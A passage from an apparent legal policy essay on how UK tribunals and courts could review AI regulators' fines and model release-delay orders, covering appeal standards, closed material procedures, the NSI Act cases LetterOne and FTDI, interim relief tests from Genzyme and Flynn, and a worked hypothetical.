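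Under the data protection model, a tribunal could replace both the fine and the order with its own decisions, which would suit the developer best. It would also give judges the most influence over how much risk the public should bear from a new AI model. Judges have more experience of deciding what punishment fits a breach than of deciding how long to hold back a new technology.

Under the financial services model, the tribunal could direct the regulator to impose a £12 million fine, but it could not shorten the delay merely because it preferred six weeks. It could still resolve disputes of fact. If it found that the regulator had scored the tests wrongly, for example, the regulator would have to reconsider the delay using the correct scores.

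### When both decisions rest on one test result

Having different appeal standards for a fine and an order can cause problems when both depend on the same fact. Suppose the regulator had asked for a version of the model with every safeguard switched off. The model completed 21 of the 30 simulated attacks, with or without hints. The test log recorded a refusal in the other nine.

The regulator concludes that the developer secretly left a filter on, and fines the developer for withholding full access. The regulator's main reason for the 12-week delay is that the model could have completed more attacks without the filter. The developer says there was no filter. It claims that the regulator's test software crashed nine times and recorded each crash as a refusal.

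In a merits appeal against the fine, the tribunal hears from engineers on both sides, examines the software, finds that it crashed, and cancels the fine. In the challenge to the delay, the tribunal asks only whether the regulator had enough evidence to reach its view rationally. The log recorded nine refusals and nobody had noticed a fault at the time, so the tribunal upholds the order. The developer has now proved there was no filter but still cannot release the model.

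The two rulings are technically consistent, though few people outside the courtroom would find the explanation satisfying: in one case the tribunal decided what had happened, and in the other it decided what the regulator was entitled to believe. For the same reason, if the regulator first won the challenge to the delay, it could not use that ruling as proof of a filter when defending the fine.

The same evidence can sometimes justify different results for a fine and a delay order. The developer should get the benefit of any real doubt about a breach, but a delay order is about risk. Evidence of a 40% chance that a filter was hiding dangerous abilities would be too weak to support a fine but might justify caution. The tribunal would then cancel the fine because the regulator had not proved the filter existed, and the delay could reasonably continue.

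The result is much harder to defend when the tribunal positively finds that there was no filter. The developer could ask the regulator to lift the order, and could then challenge a refusal. The regulator would struggle to defend that refusal if it simply insisted on its original view. In Evans (2015), a case about the then Prince Charles's letters to ministers, the Supreme Court quashed the Attorney General's attempt to override a tribunal that had heard the evidence. The developer might also rely on the rule about mistakes of fact from *E v Home Secretary*, since the tribunal's finding would help to show that the facts were no longer in dispute. The regulator could still keep the delay in place if its other evidence justified it.

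This problem could arise under existing law. When the CMA finds that a company has broken a digital markets rule, it can fine the company and order it to change its behaviour. The company can bring the fuller appeal against the fine but can only seek judicial review of the order, although both rest on the same breach. Both challenges go to the CAT, so one panel could hear them together and examine the evidence once. But if the panel applied the two standards separately, it could still find no breach when deciding the fine and then uphold an order that assumed there was one.

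Parliament could avoid this by using one standard for both decisions. But judicial review would leave the fine open to a challenge under Article 6, while a merits appeal would let the tribunal replace the regulator's judgement about public safety with its own.

The financial services model seems the best fit for this problem. The tribunal would decide once whether there was a filter, and the decisions on the fine and the order would both have to be based on its answer. The tribunal would also decide whether to uphold the fine, while the regulator would decide what the finding meant for the 12-week delay order. The model's main drawback is that engineers would have to give evidence and face cross-examination before anyone reconsidered that order. A tribunal could shorten this wait by holding a short early hearing on the disputed test result alone and considering the size of the fine later.

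## Challenges to decisions based on national security evidence

An early hearing on a disputed test result would help the developer only if the developer could see the result. Some of the evidence for an order delaying a model's release might be secret. For example, an intelligence agency could have learned from an informant that a hostile group planned to use the model against British hospitals, and telling the developer might expose the informant. Test results can also be dangerous to publish, because a full log of how testers got the model to break into a power company's network would help anyone who wanted to do the same.

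The best recent guide to such cases is the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block or undo company takeovers. Ministers could not ordinarily use it to stop a model's release, because it deals with changes of ownership. But Parliament could copy its system of review for frontier AI.

### How ministers make orders under the 2021 Act

A minister who suspects that a takeover threatens national security can "call it in" for assessment. The assessment lasts 30 working days, and the minister can add another 45. Officials in the government's Investment Security Unit prepare papers on the risk, the possible remedies and the company's arguments (Farbey, 2024, *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*). The minister then either clears the takeover or makes a final order, which may impose conditions or require a sale.

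To make an order, the minister must be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that a risk to national security has arisen. The minister must also "reasonably consider" that the order is necessary and proportionate. Like "considers" in Cérélia, this wording gives the decision-maker substantial freedom. Disobeying an order without a reasonable excuse is an offence with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

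The only way to challenge an order in court is judicial review. The company must file its claim within 28 days, instead of the usual three months, and the court can accept a late claim only in exceptional circumstances. The company can also ask the minister to change or cancel the order, but the minister need not consider the request unless circumstances have materially changed.

### LetterOne

LetterOne is an investment group founded by Russian businessmen. In January 2021 it bought a company with no operations for £100 and turned it into Upp, a broadband provider in East Anglia. A senior official had told LetterOne beforehand that she could not imagine ministers intervening.

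Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed the government's view. The UK sanctioned four of LetterOne's five founders, and the National Cyber Security Centre warned that Upp's owners could misuse customers' data, disrupt the network or spy through it. In December 2022 the business secretary ordered LetterOne to sell Upp.

LetterOne accepted that its ownership created a risk, but said ministers should have imposed safeguards instead of ordering a sale. The safeguards included limits on what Upp could tell its owners, government approval of directors and independent audits. LetterOne argued that the order was disproportionate and irrational, that the minister had made inadequate enquiries, and that he owed it full compensation. It also complained that officials had not told it enough about the risk or about their doubts over the safeguards.

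The High Court heard part of the case in secret and dismissed the claim in November 2024. The law firm Greenwoods, in *What happened in the first judicial review of the NSI Act?*, called the judgment a significant victory for the government.

LetterOne argued that the Investment Security Unit had no special expertise, and that the court was therefore as well placed as the minister to choose between a sale and safeguards. Farbey rejected this because Parliament had given the judgement about risk to the minister, the unit could draw on experts across government, and a mistake could endanger the public. On the last point, she quoted an earlier ruling that such decisions belong to "persons whom the people have elected and whom they can remove".

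An independent AI regulator could rely on the first two reasons, but less easily on the third, because voters cannot remove it. Courts would still respect its technical judgement, as they do the CMA's, but might defer to it less than to a minister on how much danger the country should accept.

LetterOne lost its appeal over compensation in the Court of Appeal in *L1T FM Holdings Limited -v- Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025). It has since told the Supreme Court that the forced sale unlawfully deprived it of Upp's market value, according to Law360's *LetterOne Says UK Must Compensate It For Forced Sale*. No ruling had been reported as of December 2026. Even if LetterOne wins, a developer facing a temporary delay would have a weaker claim to compensation because it would still own its model.

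### FTDI

Future Technology Devices International (FTDI), registered in Glasgow, designs USB chips. In December 2021 a holding company owned by Chinese funds bought 80.2% of it for about $414 million, according to City AM's *Chinese-owned UK chipmaker still awaiting sale after government order*. The funds' general partner was a state-backed private equity firm. In November 2024 the Cabinet Office minister Pat McFadden ordered the holding company to sell its entire stake.

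In *FTDI Holding Ltd v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*, the company asked the High Court to suspend the order until the court decided the case. Singh and Chamberlain (2025) refused. They said that the court, not the government, weighs the public interest against the company's interests, but that it must accept a minister's view of how serious a national security risk is unless that view is irrational or otherwise unlawful. The government had explained the substance of this risk only in secret. The judges read the evidence and could not call the minister's view irrational.

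The company had also argued that it might have to sell before the court decided its challenge. The judges thought this unlikely, because they had ordered a quick hearing and the sale would take time to arrange. A developer facing a release-delay order would start losing revenue immediately, so its case for interim relief would be stronger on this point. That case would still have to outweigh the national security risk.

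At a first hearing in December, the minister agreed to postpone the company's deadline for a draft sale plan by a few weeks, to 17 January, the day after the court heard the application.

The main ruling came in July 2025, in *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*. Butcher (2025), with whom Lord Justice Edis agreed, rejected five of the company's six grounds, and the order stood.

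The court looked closely at the facts when the dispute was about procedure. A minister has six months to call in a takeover after becoming aware of it. The company argued that the minister had called in this 2021 takeover too late, because officials had seen evidence of it in 2022. The judges rejected the government's argument that only the minister's personal knowledge counted, and let the company cross-examine two officials about what they had known, which is rare in judicial review. The officials had been investigating a different deal, which later collapsed, and had not realised that the 2021 takeover mattered, so the minister had acted in time.

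The judges examined the security risk with more restraint. They had to decide for themselves whether the order was proportionate, not just whether the minister's view was rational. But they gave great weight to his assessment that only a sale would reduce the risk enough. Butcher agreed with a remark in the LetterOne judgment that the difference between the two approaches is "conceptually sound but in practice small".

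The company's one valid argument was that the order did not adequately state the reasons for it, which the Act requires. The order covered each risk in a single sentence before stating that a sale was necessary and proportionate. Butcher called the relevant paragraphs "largely formulaic, uninformative and by no means comprehensive". He left the order in place because the minister had proper reasons in his officials' advice, and Parliament had not said that an order without reasons would be invalid.

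The order's brief reasons were also misleading. They cited the risk that British chip technology could go to China and the risk that FTDI's owners could disrupt critical infrastructure. Officials had advised that only the infrastructure risk justified a sale, and that an order to deal with the technology risk would be neither necessary nor proportionate. The order gave no indication of this, and City AM later reported the technology risk as the reason ministers had acted.

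### How a closed material procedure works

Both cases used a closed material procedure, in which the court sees secret evidence that the challenger does not. The Justice and Security Act 2013 sets out how it works, and the FTDI case shows the steps:

1. The government asks the court to declare that a closed procedure may be used. The court must find that the case would otherwise require someone to disclose material that would damage national security, and that a closed procedure would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. In FTDI the government applied nine days after the company sued, and a judge agreed four days later.
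2. The Attorney General appoints special advocates, who are security-cleared barristers. They act in the company's interests, but the company is not their client. Once they have read the secret evidence, they need the court's permission to discuss the case with the company.
3. The government applies to withhold particular documents, and the special advocates can argue that the company should see more. In FTDI the government agreed to release some of the material it had first wanted to keep secret. The judge must let it withhold anything that would damage national security, but can consider whether to require a summary.
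4. The government files open and closed versions of its defence and evidence. The company's lawyers answer the open version and the special advocates answer the closed one.
5. The judges hear as much as they can in open court. The company and its lawyers then leave while the special advocates argue about the secret evidence.
6. The judges write an open judgment and a closed one, and the company can read only the open one.

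Suppose the secret evidence in the AI case is an informant's report that the hostile group has bought stolen customer accounts to get round the developer's identity checks. The special advocates could ask whether the informant was reliable and the report out of date. But the developer's engineers might know that their system detects stolen accounts within minutes, and the advocates could not freely ask them about it.

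The closed material procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013 is available in the High Court, Scotland's Court of Session and the appeal courts above them, but not in the Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT). In *Al Rawi* (2011), the Supreme Court held that courts cannot adopt a closed procedure for an ordinary civil claim unless Parliament authorises it. If Parliament sent AI appeals to the CAT and expected some to involve intelligence, it would be wise to write a closed procedure into the statute.

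### What the challenger must be told

The strongest right to disclosure comes from a 2009 House of Lords ruling on control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. The Law Lords held that a suspect must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions, even if the details stay secret.

It is unclear whether companies have the same right. In the FTDI case, the government argued that it applied only to people whose most important rights were at stake. Butcher did not decide the point because he thought the company had been told enough anyway.

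Officials had told the company little. They wrote that its control of FTDI "could be used to disrupt" critical infrastructure that used FTDI's products, and linked to a web page listing 13 broad sectors. The company replied that it could not find any critical infrastructure that relied on its chips, and asked which infrastructure was in danger. It also argued that it could not manipulate its chips after selling them.

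The judge took the company's detailed reply as evidence that it had known enough. This inference is not very convincing, because a company can answer a vague allegation at length by guessing what it means. However, he had also read the secret evidence and heard from the special advocates, and another judge had already decided that the company needed no further detail about the risk.

If courts took the same approach to AI, a regulator might have to tell the developer only that a hostile group was likely to use its model to attack hospitals. The developer could describe its safeguards in general terms but could not show that they would stop that group.

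### Confidentiality rings

Courts and tribunals protect commercial secrets differently, through a *confidentiality ring*. Named people, usually outside lawyers and experts, promise to use the documents only for the case and not to show them to anyone outside the ring. A party often cannot see the most sensitive documents itself, but its own lawyers can read them, discuss them with its chosen expert and question the other side's witnesses about them.

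A confidentiality ring would suit the regulator's secret test questions. The developer's lawyers and an outside security specialist could check the scoring, while the material stayed hidden from the staff who train its models. The ring could also protect a rival developer's results if the regulator had compared the two companies' models.

A confidentiality ring could also work for some dangerous test results. The developer already has the model and could perhaps reproduce the attacks, so there would often be little reason to hide the test log from it. The main danger would come from publication, so the court could admit the developer's security staff to the ring and hear that part of the case in private. The government would have a better case for a closed procedure if the log revealed an unrepaired weakness in a real power network or drew on intelligence about how a hostile state attacks.

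### Security decisions in telecoms

In telecoms, Parliament has also restricted appeals against an independent regulator's security decisions. Even after the 2017 switch to judicial review principles, companies could argue that rules derived from EU law required the CAT to take due account of the merits. Section 13 of the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 removes that argument for specified security decisions by Ofcom, requiring the CAT to apply ordinary judicial review principles without giving the merits any special weight.

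The section does not apply to ministers. Under the same Act, ministers can designate a supplier as a security risk and order telecoms companies to stop using its equipment, as they did with Huawei. A challenge to such an order would normally go to the High Court.

### Orders that a supplier might never see

In August 2026 the government proposed similar powers for other sectors in amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The House of Lords' *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) calls them "vendor-related directions". These powers are separate from the Bill's later AI clause.

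*UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes proposed powers that would let a senior minister order companies in sectors such as energy, water, transport and health to stop buying from a supplier, or to restrict, disable or remove products they already used. If those products included AI models, a developer could lose its customers in these sectors without receiving an order itself.

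Ministers would normally have to consult the customer and the supplier before making an order, but could skip this on national security grounds. They would not have to send the order to the supplier, though the telecoms law requires this. A public notice would name the company that received the order but not necessarily the supplier, and ministers could forbid that company to discuss it. Each year, ministers would report to Parliament on the number of orders made and the sectors involved.

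A supplier that found out about the order could probably seek judicial review, since losing business would give it an obvious interest in the order. But it might know only that a hospital had cancelled its contract and that ministers had sent the hospital an order about an unnamed supplier. It could ask the government, but if the government refused to answer, the supplier's lawyers would have little to put in a claim.

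The time limit could expire before the supplier learned of the order. The court would probably allow a late claim if the supplier acted quickly once it found out. In the FTDI case, the judges said they would have extended even the strict 28-day limit if necessary, partly because the company had not known at the time what officials knew.

The customer could bring its own challenge, but would have less reason to if it could easily switch suppliers. Parliament could reduce the problem by requiring ministers to notify the supplier unless a judge agreed that doing so would damage national security. A special advocate could argue the supplier's side before the judge.

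### Ministers or an independent regulator

There is a good case for ministers to take decisions that depend on intelligence. They can see material that agencies may not want to share with a new regulator, weigh it against diplomatic and economic concerns, and answer to Parliament if they get it wrong. Courts are also less likely to overturn a minister's order than a regulator's, which reduces the risk that a dangerous model goes on sale because a judge weighed uncertain intelligence differently.

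It is hard to say how much less likely. Ministers made 17 final orders under the 2021 Act in 2024–25 (Mondaq's *UK Blocks Acquisition Of Communications Business On National Security Grounds*, 2026) and nine in 2025–26 (Mayer Brown's *From Classified Materials To Classified Adverts*, 2026). The FTDI case was only the second challenge a court had decided (CMS's *UK High Court rejects second challenge under UK investment screening regime*). LetterOne's solicitors ask in the title of an article whether such challenges are "merely difficult, or impossible" (Akin Gump's *Challenging Final Orders Under the NSIA*). Two defeats are too few to show that challenges are impossible, but they would discourage most companies.

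Companies learn little from ministers' decisions because the published details are, as Mondaq describes them, "extremely brief". When ministers blocked the sale of the communications company TTG Global to a Chinese buyer in June 2026, they said only that TTG supplied critical services and held sensitive data. RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* says it is uncertain which capabilities the government will decide Britain must control. The lack of fuller reasons also makes it harder to tell whether ministers have used a security power to protect a favoured company.

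A regulator that published proper reasons would give developers more useful information. If it said that a model had completed nine of 30 attacks without help and that its safeguards had failed against stolen accounts, the developer could fix the safeguards and ask for an earlier release. Other developers could test for the same weakness. Courts would also find more mistakes in the regulator's orders and quash more of them. That would be harmful if the model is dangerous, but the added scrutiny would make the regulator more careful.

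Most release-delay orders would probably depend mainly on test results, so an independent regulator should normally make them and publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A separate ministerial power would make sense when the decisive evidence is intelligence that the developer cannot see. Parliament would need to define that power narrowly, or ministers could avoid publishing reasons by adding minor intelligence to a case that depends mainly on test results.

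The FTDI ruling shows that a legal duty to give reasons may achieve little by itself, whoever makes the order. Parliament could legislate for orders to lapse after seven days unless the developer has received a statement of the specific risk and any evidence that can safely be disclosed. The full reasons could go in a closed document written at the same time, so that a court could check that the government had not invented them later.

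## Whether an order or fine takes effect during a challenge

In UK regulatory law, a company that challenges an order usually has to obey it in the meantime. A developer ordered not to release a model would therefore usually have to hold it back until the case ended. If a company appeals against a fine, it can often wait for the result before paying.

### The default rules

*Part I Competition* of the Competition Act 1998 expressly provides that an appeal against a fine, or against its amount, suspends the fine, but that no other appeal suspends the decision it challenges. When Pfizer and Flynn first appealed in the phenytoin case, they could therefore delay paying their fines but still had to cut their prices.

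Merger decisions stay in force during a challenge unless the CAT directs otherwise, under *Review of decisions under Part 3* in the Enterprise Act. The digital markets regime has the same rule for orders, in *Applications for review etc*. But section 114 of the Enterprise Act governs digital markets fines, so a company that appeals need not pay until the CAT has decided the appeal.

The *Online Safety Act 2023* has no rule on whether a decision takes effect during a challenge, apart from its pause for appeals against a listing on the register. A public body's decision normally binds people until a court or tribunal sets it aside, so a company should assume it has to comply.

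| Decision | Does a challenge suspend it? |
| --- | --- |
| Competition Act fine | Yes |
| Competition Act direction | No, unless the CAT suspends it |
| Merger decision, other than a fine | No, unless the CAT suspends it |
| Digital markets order | No, unless the CAT suspends it |
| Digital markets fine | Yes |
| Listing on Ofcom's register | Yes, as regards the extra duties |
| Online Safety Act notice, confirmation decision or fine | The Act has no rule, so probably not |

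Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom's penalty notice must set a deadline for payment. If the company doesn't pay, Schedule 13 requires Ofcom to get an order from the county court or the High Court before it can collect the money in England and Wales. A judge could presumably wait for the Upper Tribunal's ruling before making that order, so the company might not be forced to pay during its appeal.

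The gap matters more for a notice that requires a company to change its service, because it is unclear how the Upper Tribunal could suspend one. *Case management powers* (2020), a version of the tribunal's rules from before the Online Safety Act, let the tribunal suspend decisions in financial services and wholesale energy cases, and fines in financial sanctions cases. The Tribunal Procedure Committee proposed no similar power when it consulted in 2026 on adapting the rules for appeals against Ofcom. A company could argue that the tribunal has an implied power to suspend a notice, because Parliament gave it the High Court's powers over matters incidental to its work. If Parliament copied section 168 for frontier AI, it could avoid this argument by adding an express power to suspend.

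Copying the financial services rule would be harsh on developers. The tribunal can suspend a decision only if satisfied that this would not prejudice the people the decision protects, the market or the stability of the financial system. It refused to suspend the Financial Conduct Authority's decision to remove a consumer credit firm's permission to exercise a lender's rights in a case brought by the firm, PFI (Upper Tribunal's *[2020] UKUT 0002 (TCC)* (2020)). Under a rule like this, the size of the developer's loss would not matter unless the developer first showed that releasing the model would not put the public at risk.

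Data protection law is much more favourable to companies. A company that appeals against an enforcement notice need not comply until the appeal ends, unless the regulator has stated that the matter is urgent and given reasons. The company can then ask a court to set the urgency statement aside. This approach would work well for an AI regulator's routine orders, such as a demand for better record-keeping. But the regulator would probably call every release-delay order urgent, since a developer could otherwise avoid the delay by appealing.

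### The test in the ordinary courts

If the law does not suspend an order automatically, the developer has to ask for interim relief. English courts start from *American Cyanamid v Ethicon*, a House of Lords case of 1975 about a patent for surgical stitches. American Cyanamid wanted to keep Ethicon's rival product off the market until the trial. The Law Lords said that a judge should not try to predict the winner at that stage, and should ask three questions instead:

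1. Does the claimant have an arguable case, or in the court's words a serious question to be tried?
2. Would damages after the trial be an adequate remedy? If money would fully compensate the claimant, the judge refuses the injunction. If it would not, the judge considers whether the claimant could compensate the defendant for any loss the injunction caused. The claimant usually has to promise to do so, in an *undertaking in damages*.
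3. If damages would not fully protect either side, where does the balance of convenience lie? The judge compares the harm from wrongly refusing the injunction with the harm from wrongly granting it. If the two are about equal, the judge usually leaves things as they are.

The question about damages seldom decides a case against a public body. English law gives no general right to compensation for an unlawful decision, so a developer that lost £48 million to an unlawful delay would probably never recover it. The regulator would lose no money if the court allowed the model's release, and the people its order was meant to protect would not be parties to the case.

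Most of these applications therefore depend on the balance of convenience, in which the courts also weigh the public interest in enforcing a decision that may turn out to be lawful. In *Factortame* (1990), the owners of Spanish-controlled fishing boats wanted to suspend an Act of Parliament that kept their boats off the British register. Lord Goff said a court should not normally stop an authority from enforcing an apparently valid law unless the challenge looked strong enough to justify such an exceptional step. The owners won their injunction because they had a strong case under European law and faced serious losses that nobody would repay.

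A court might suspend a release-delay order more readily than an Act of Parliament, because the order would not have an Act's authority. But the developer would need more than an arguable case if the regulator had credible evidence of danger. If the danger concerned national security, the FTDI ruling suggests that the developer would have very little chance of getting the order suspended.

Federal courts in the United States require more at the outset. An applicant must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour it. The Supreme Court set out this test in 2008, when it lifted restrictions on the US Navy's use of sonar, which environmental groups said harmed whales. A developer with a 20% chance of winning could have an arguable case in London, but would probably fail the first part of the US test.

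### The test in the Competition Appeal Tribunal

The Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT) does not treat *American Cyanamid* as decisive and has instead adapted the approach of the European courts. Its *Judgment on Interim Relief* (2003), in the Genzyme case, explains that a competition appeal is not a dispute between two private parties, and assumes that the regulator does not have to offer an undertaking in damages. The CAT also wanted a test that would work the same way throughout the UK, and Scottish courts do not necessarily apply *American Cyanamid* as English courts do.

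Rule 24 of the CAT's 2015 rules currently lets it suspend all or part of a decision, or grant early any remedy it could grant at the end of the case. In urgent cases it can give whatever directions it thinks appropriate to prevent significant damage to someone or to protect the public interest. It has to consider the urgency, the harm to the applicant if it refuses, the effect on competition if it agrees, and any offer of an undertaking in damages.

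In practice the CAT asks five questions, which it updated in the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment on Interim Relief* (2017), the Flynn ruling:

1. Are the applicant's arguments at least "not entirely ungrounded"?
2. Is the matter urgent?
3. Is the applicant likely to suffer significant damage without interim relief?
4. How would granting or refusing relief affect competition, or other people's interests?
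5. Where does the balance of interests lie, taking account of any undertaking in damages?

The answers to the first three questions determine whether the CAT has the power to act. The rules used to require "serious and irreparable damage", but since 2015 "significant damage" has been enough. The invented developer would probably pass this stage, because it would be losing £4 million a week. The CAT then decides whether it should act by considering the last two questions and looking again at the damage to the applicant.

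Rule 24 covers any decision challenged in the CAT, whether on the merits or on judicial review principles. Parliament's choice between these standards would therefore not change the test for interim relief, though it could affect the developer's chances of winning the challenge and so how strong its application for relief appeared.

### Why Genzyme won a suspension

Genzyme sold Cerezyme, a drug for Gaucher disease, a rare inherited disorder that can enlarge the liver and spleen and damage the bones. About 180 patients in the UK took it, and it cost the NHS about £100,000 a year for each of them. Many received it by infusion at home. Until 2001 Genzyme paid another company, Healthcare at Home, to deliver the drug and provide nurses. Genzyme then ended that contract and set up its own home care business.

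Healthcare at Home kept some of its patients, but it had to buy the drug at £2.975 a unit, the same price the NHS paid it, so it earned almost nothing for its nursing and deliveries. In March 2003 the OFT decided that Genzyme was abusing a dominant position, and directed it to price the drug separately from home care and to supply rivals on that basis.

Genzyme asked the CAT to suspend the directions. The CAT's president, Sir Christopher Bellamy, thought the company's arguments deserved a fuller hearing. He did not regard lost revenue as irreparable damage in itself, since Genzyme's survival was not in doubt. But the directions would force the company to reorganise its business, and the NHS would probably resist returning to the old arrangements if Genzyme won its appeal.

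Bellamy then considered how a suspension would affect others. Healthcare at Home had already worked for two years at a loss or for no profit, and might give up before the appeal ended. The OFT's decision would then be largely useless even if the CAT upheld it, because Genzyme would have no competitor left in home care. Patients might lose nurses they knew, and the specialist hospitals wanted Healthcare at Home to stay.

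He suspended the directions on condition that Genzyme discounted the drug it supplied for Healthcare at Home's patients. To set the discount, he estimated what Healthcare at Home needed to cover its nursing, deliveries and some of its overheads, with no profit. He kept the discount small because nobody would repay Genzyme if it won its appeal.

At the end of the first hearing, on 16 April, Bellamy temporarily suspended the directions, on the basis of promises from Genzyme, to cover the weeks before his full ruling on 6 May.

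The CAT later upheld the finding that Genzyme had squeezed its rival's margin. In 2005 it ordered Genzyme to supply home care companies at a discount of at least 20p a unit, according to Mondaq (2005). The OFT had asked for a discount of about 14.5p as an interim measure, so the temporary terms had not been excessive. They had also kept a competitor in business long enough to benefit from the final order.

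### Why Flynn did not

The CMA's phenytoin decision in December 2016 gave Flynn until 23 January 2017 to make its first price cut. Flynn applied for interim relief on 23 December, before filing its appeal. The CAT heard the application on 17 January and ruled two days later.

Flynn argued that it would lose money it could never recover, that the directions were too vague to follow because they set no price, and that it could not raise its prices again if it won. The CAT accepted only part of this. Flynn stood to lose at least several million pounds a year, which was significant for a company with a turnover of about £51 million. But it already had a plan for making the first price cut, and Pfizer was going to comply without asking for a suspension.

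The CAT rejected Flynn's claim that prices could never rise again, for lack of evidence. Flynn said that if it cut its prices, a rival manufacturer would cut its prices too. But clinical guidance advised against switching capsules, so the CAT could not see how the rival would stop Flynn from raising its prices again.

The CAT weighed Flynn's losses against the harm to the NHS and its patients. Local health bodies described what the price rises had cost them. The annual bill for one group in Greater Manchester had risen from £48,000 to £2 million. The bodies had to find the money within fixed budgets, so other patients went without treatment.

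Flynn offered an undertaking to repay the Department of Health the unfair part of its price if it lost the appeal. The CAT found this inadequate because it left out interest and wholesalers' extra margins, and the department would have had to share the money among more than 200 local bodies. More importantly, a payment years later could not help patients who had missed treatment in the meantime.

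The CMA also wanted the CAT to apply a strong presumption against suspending the decisions of public bodies, but the CAT thought its five questions already gave the regulator's decision enough protection. It also rejected Flynn's argument that the CMA could hardly demand immediate compliance after taking three and a half years to decide. A developer that had waited months for an AI regulator to finish its tests would be unlikely to succeed with a similar argument.

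In June 2018 the CAT set aside the CMA's finding of abuse (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, *Competition Appeal Tribunal quashes CMA's excessive pricing decision*, 2018). By then Flynn had been under the directions for more than 16 months, with no right to compensation from the CMA. The CAT's refusal to suspend the directions in January 2017 could still have been reasonable, because it had to weigh the risks before it knew the result.

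The two rulings differ mainly because Bellamy found a way to limit the harm to both sides. A discount kept Healthcare at Home in business without forcing Genzyme to change its whole pricing system. In Flynn's case the high price was itself the harm, so any suspension would have prolonged it. An AI developer would therefore do better to propose a restricted release than to ask the CAT to suspend the whole order. The developer would also need evidence of its own irreversible losses, such as a letter in which a customer states that it will sign a two-year contract with a rival if the model is not available by a certain date.

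### Amazon and ByteDance in the EU courts

The EU courts, whose approach the CAT adapted, have since dealt with two large technology companies that wanted to put off new duties.

In 2023 the European Commission designated Amazon's shop a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act. Amazon had to publish a searchable archive of the adverts on its site and offer customers recommendations that did not rely on profiling them. That September the president of the EU's General Court suspended the archive duty, because the archive would reveal confidential information that Amazon could never make secret again. He refused to suspend the duty on recommendations.

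The Commission appealed, and in March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice cancelled the suspension. He accepted that Amazon had an arguable case and would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm. But he found that the public interest outweighed Amazon's interests, because a suspension might delay the law's protections for several years and Amazon had not shown that its existence or long-term development was at stake.

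ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, asked the EU's General Court to suspend its designation as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on the most powerful platforms. It said the designation would force it to disclose valuable information about how it profiles users. In February 2024 the court's president refused, because ByteDance had not shown a real risk that confidential information would get out, or that the disclosure would cause serious and irreparable harm.

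A developer that objected to handing over its test records or internal research would face ByteDance's problem, because disclosure to a regulator that must keep the material secret does much less damage than publication. The developer would have to explain how the material might leak, or how the regulator might use it in a way that could not be undone. Amazon's defeat would matter more in a challenge to a release-delay order, because it shows that a court can accept that a company will suffer irreparable harm and still put the public interest first. But the vice-president was protecting a whole regulatory system from years of delay. The regulator would have a weaker public-interest argument for a 12-week order covering one model, unless that model was dangerous enough to make up the difference.

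### The invented case in numbers

Legal theorists have tried to describe the choice more exactly. John Leubsdorf, a US law professor, argued in 1978 that a judge who has to act before hearing the full case should aim to minimise the irreparable loss that a mistake would cause. In 1986 Richard Posner, a US appeal judge, put this into a formula in a case about the distribution of surgical staplers. The court should grant an injunction if

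P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂

where P is the chance that the applicant will win at trial, H₁ is the irreparable harm to the applicant if the court wrongly refuses the injunction, and H₂ is the irreparable harm to the other side if the court wrongly grants it.

English courts do not calculate in this way, though Lord Hoffmann expressed a similar idea in a 2009 Privy Council case. He said a court should take whichever course seems likely to cause the least irremediable prejudice to one side or the other.

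Suppose the hypothetical developer has a 20% chance of winning and the case will last at least as long as the 12-week order. If the court wrongly leaves the order in force, the developer loses £48 million. Its expected loss from that error is 20% of £48 million, or £9.6 million.

Suppose also that full release would carry a 1% risk of a cyber attack causing £3 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of £30 million. Posner's formula multiplies this by the 80% probability that the regulator was right, giving £24 million. This is more than £9.6 million, so the court should refuse relief.

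The developer then offers a limited release to vetted customers, with the most dangerous cyber functions disabled. This would save half its revenue and cut the risk of an attack to 0.1%. The benefit to the developer is 20% of £24 million, or £4.8 million. The expected harm to the public is 0.1% of £3 billion, or £3 million, which falls to £2.4 million after the 80% weighting. The court should therefore grant relief on those conditions.

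Adding up both kinds of mistake for each option gives the same answer:

| Option | Developer's expected loss | Public's expected loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the order in force | £9.6 million | £0 | £9.6 million |
| Allow the limited release | £4.8 million | £2.4 million | £7.2 million |
| Allow full release | £0 | £24 million | £24 million |

The method is weak because its answer depends on numbers nobody knows. If the risk of an attack were below 0.4% instead of 1%, full release would be better than keeping the order. A judge could not determine from 30 simulated attacks which of those figures was closer to the truth. A dissenting judge in Posner's own case thought a formula did not suit a remedy that depends on judges' discretion.

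The 80% weighting is also doubtful in a judicial review, because a developer can win on the ground that the regulator failed to consult it even if the model is as dangerous as the regulator feared. A cautious judge would count the full £30 million for unrestricted release and £3 million for limited release. In this example, the results stay the same.

The form of challenge matters more. Suppose a merits appeal were available and raised the developer's chance of winning from 20% to 40%. Its expected loss from a wrongly maintained order would rise to £19.2 million, while the weighted harm from full release would fall to £18 million. Posner's formula would now entitle the developer to full release, even though the model had not changed. The limited release would still be better than either extreme, with a total expected loss of £11.4 million. A judge would be wise to look for such a compromise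 before allowing full release on the basis of a small difference in expected losses.

An undertaking in damages, in which the developer promises to pay for any harm, would not solve the problem. Few companies could pay £3 billion, and insurers might refuse to cover it. If the attack disabled hospitals, the CAT's reasoning about Flynn's patients would apply more strongly, because money would not make up for deaths or injuries. The undertaking would be more useful for smaller, measurable losses, such as a bank's cost of replacing customers' cards after a data theft.

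### Models that nobody can recall

The example assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. If the court let customers use the model and the regulator later won, the developer could switch the model off again. The public would have faced the risk only during the case.

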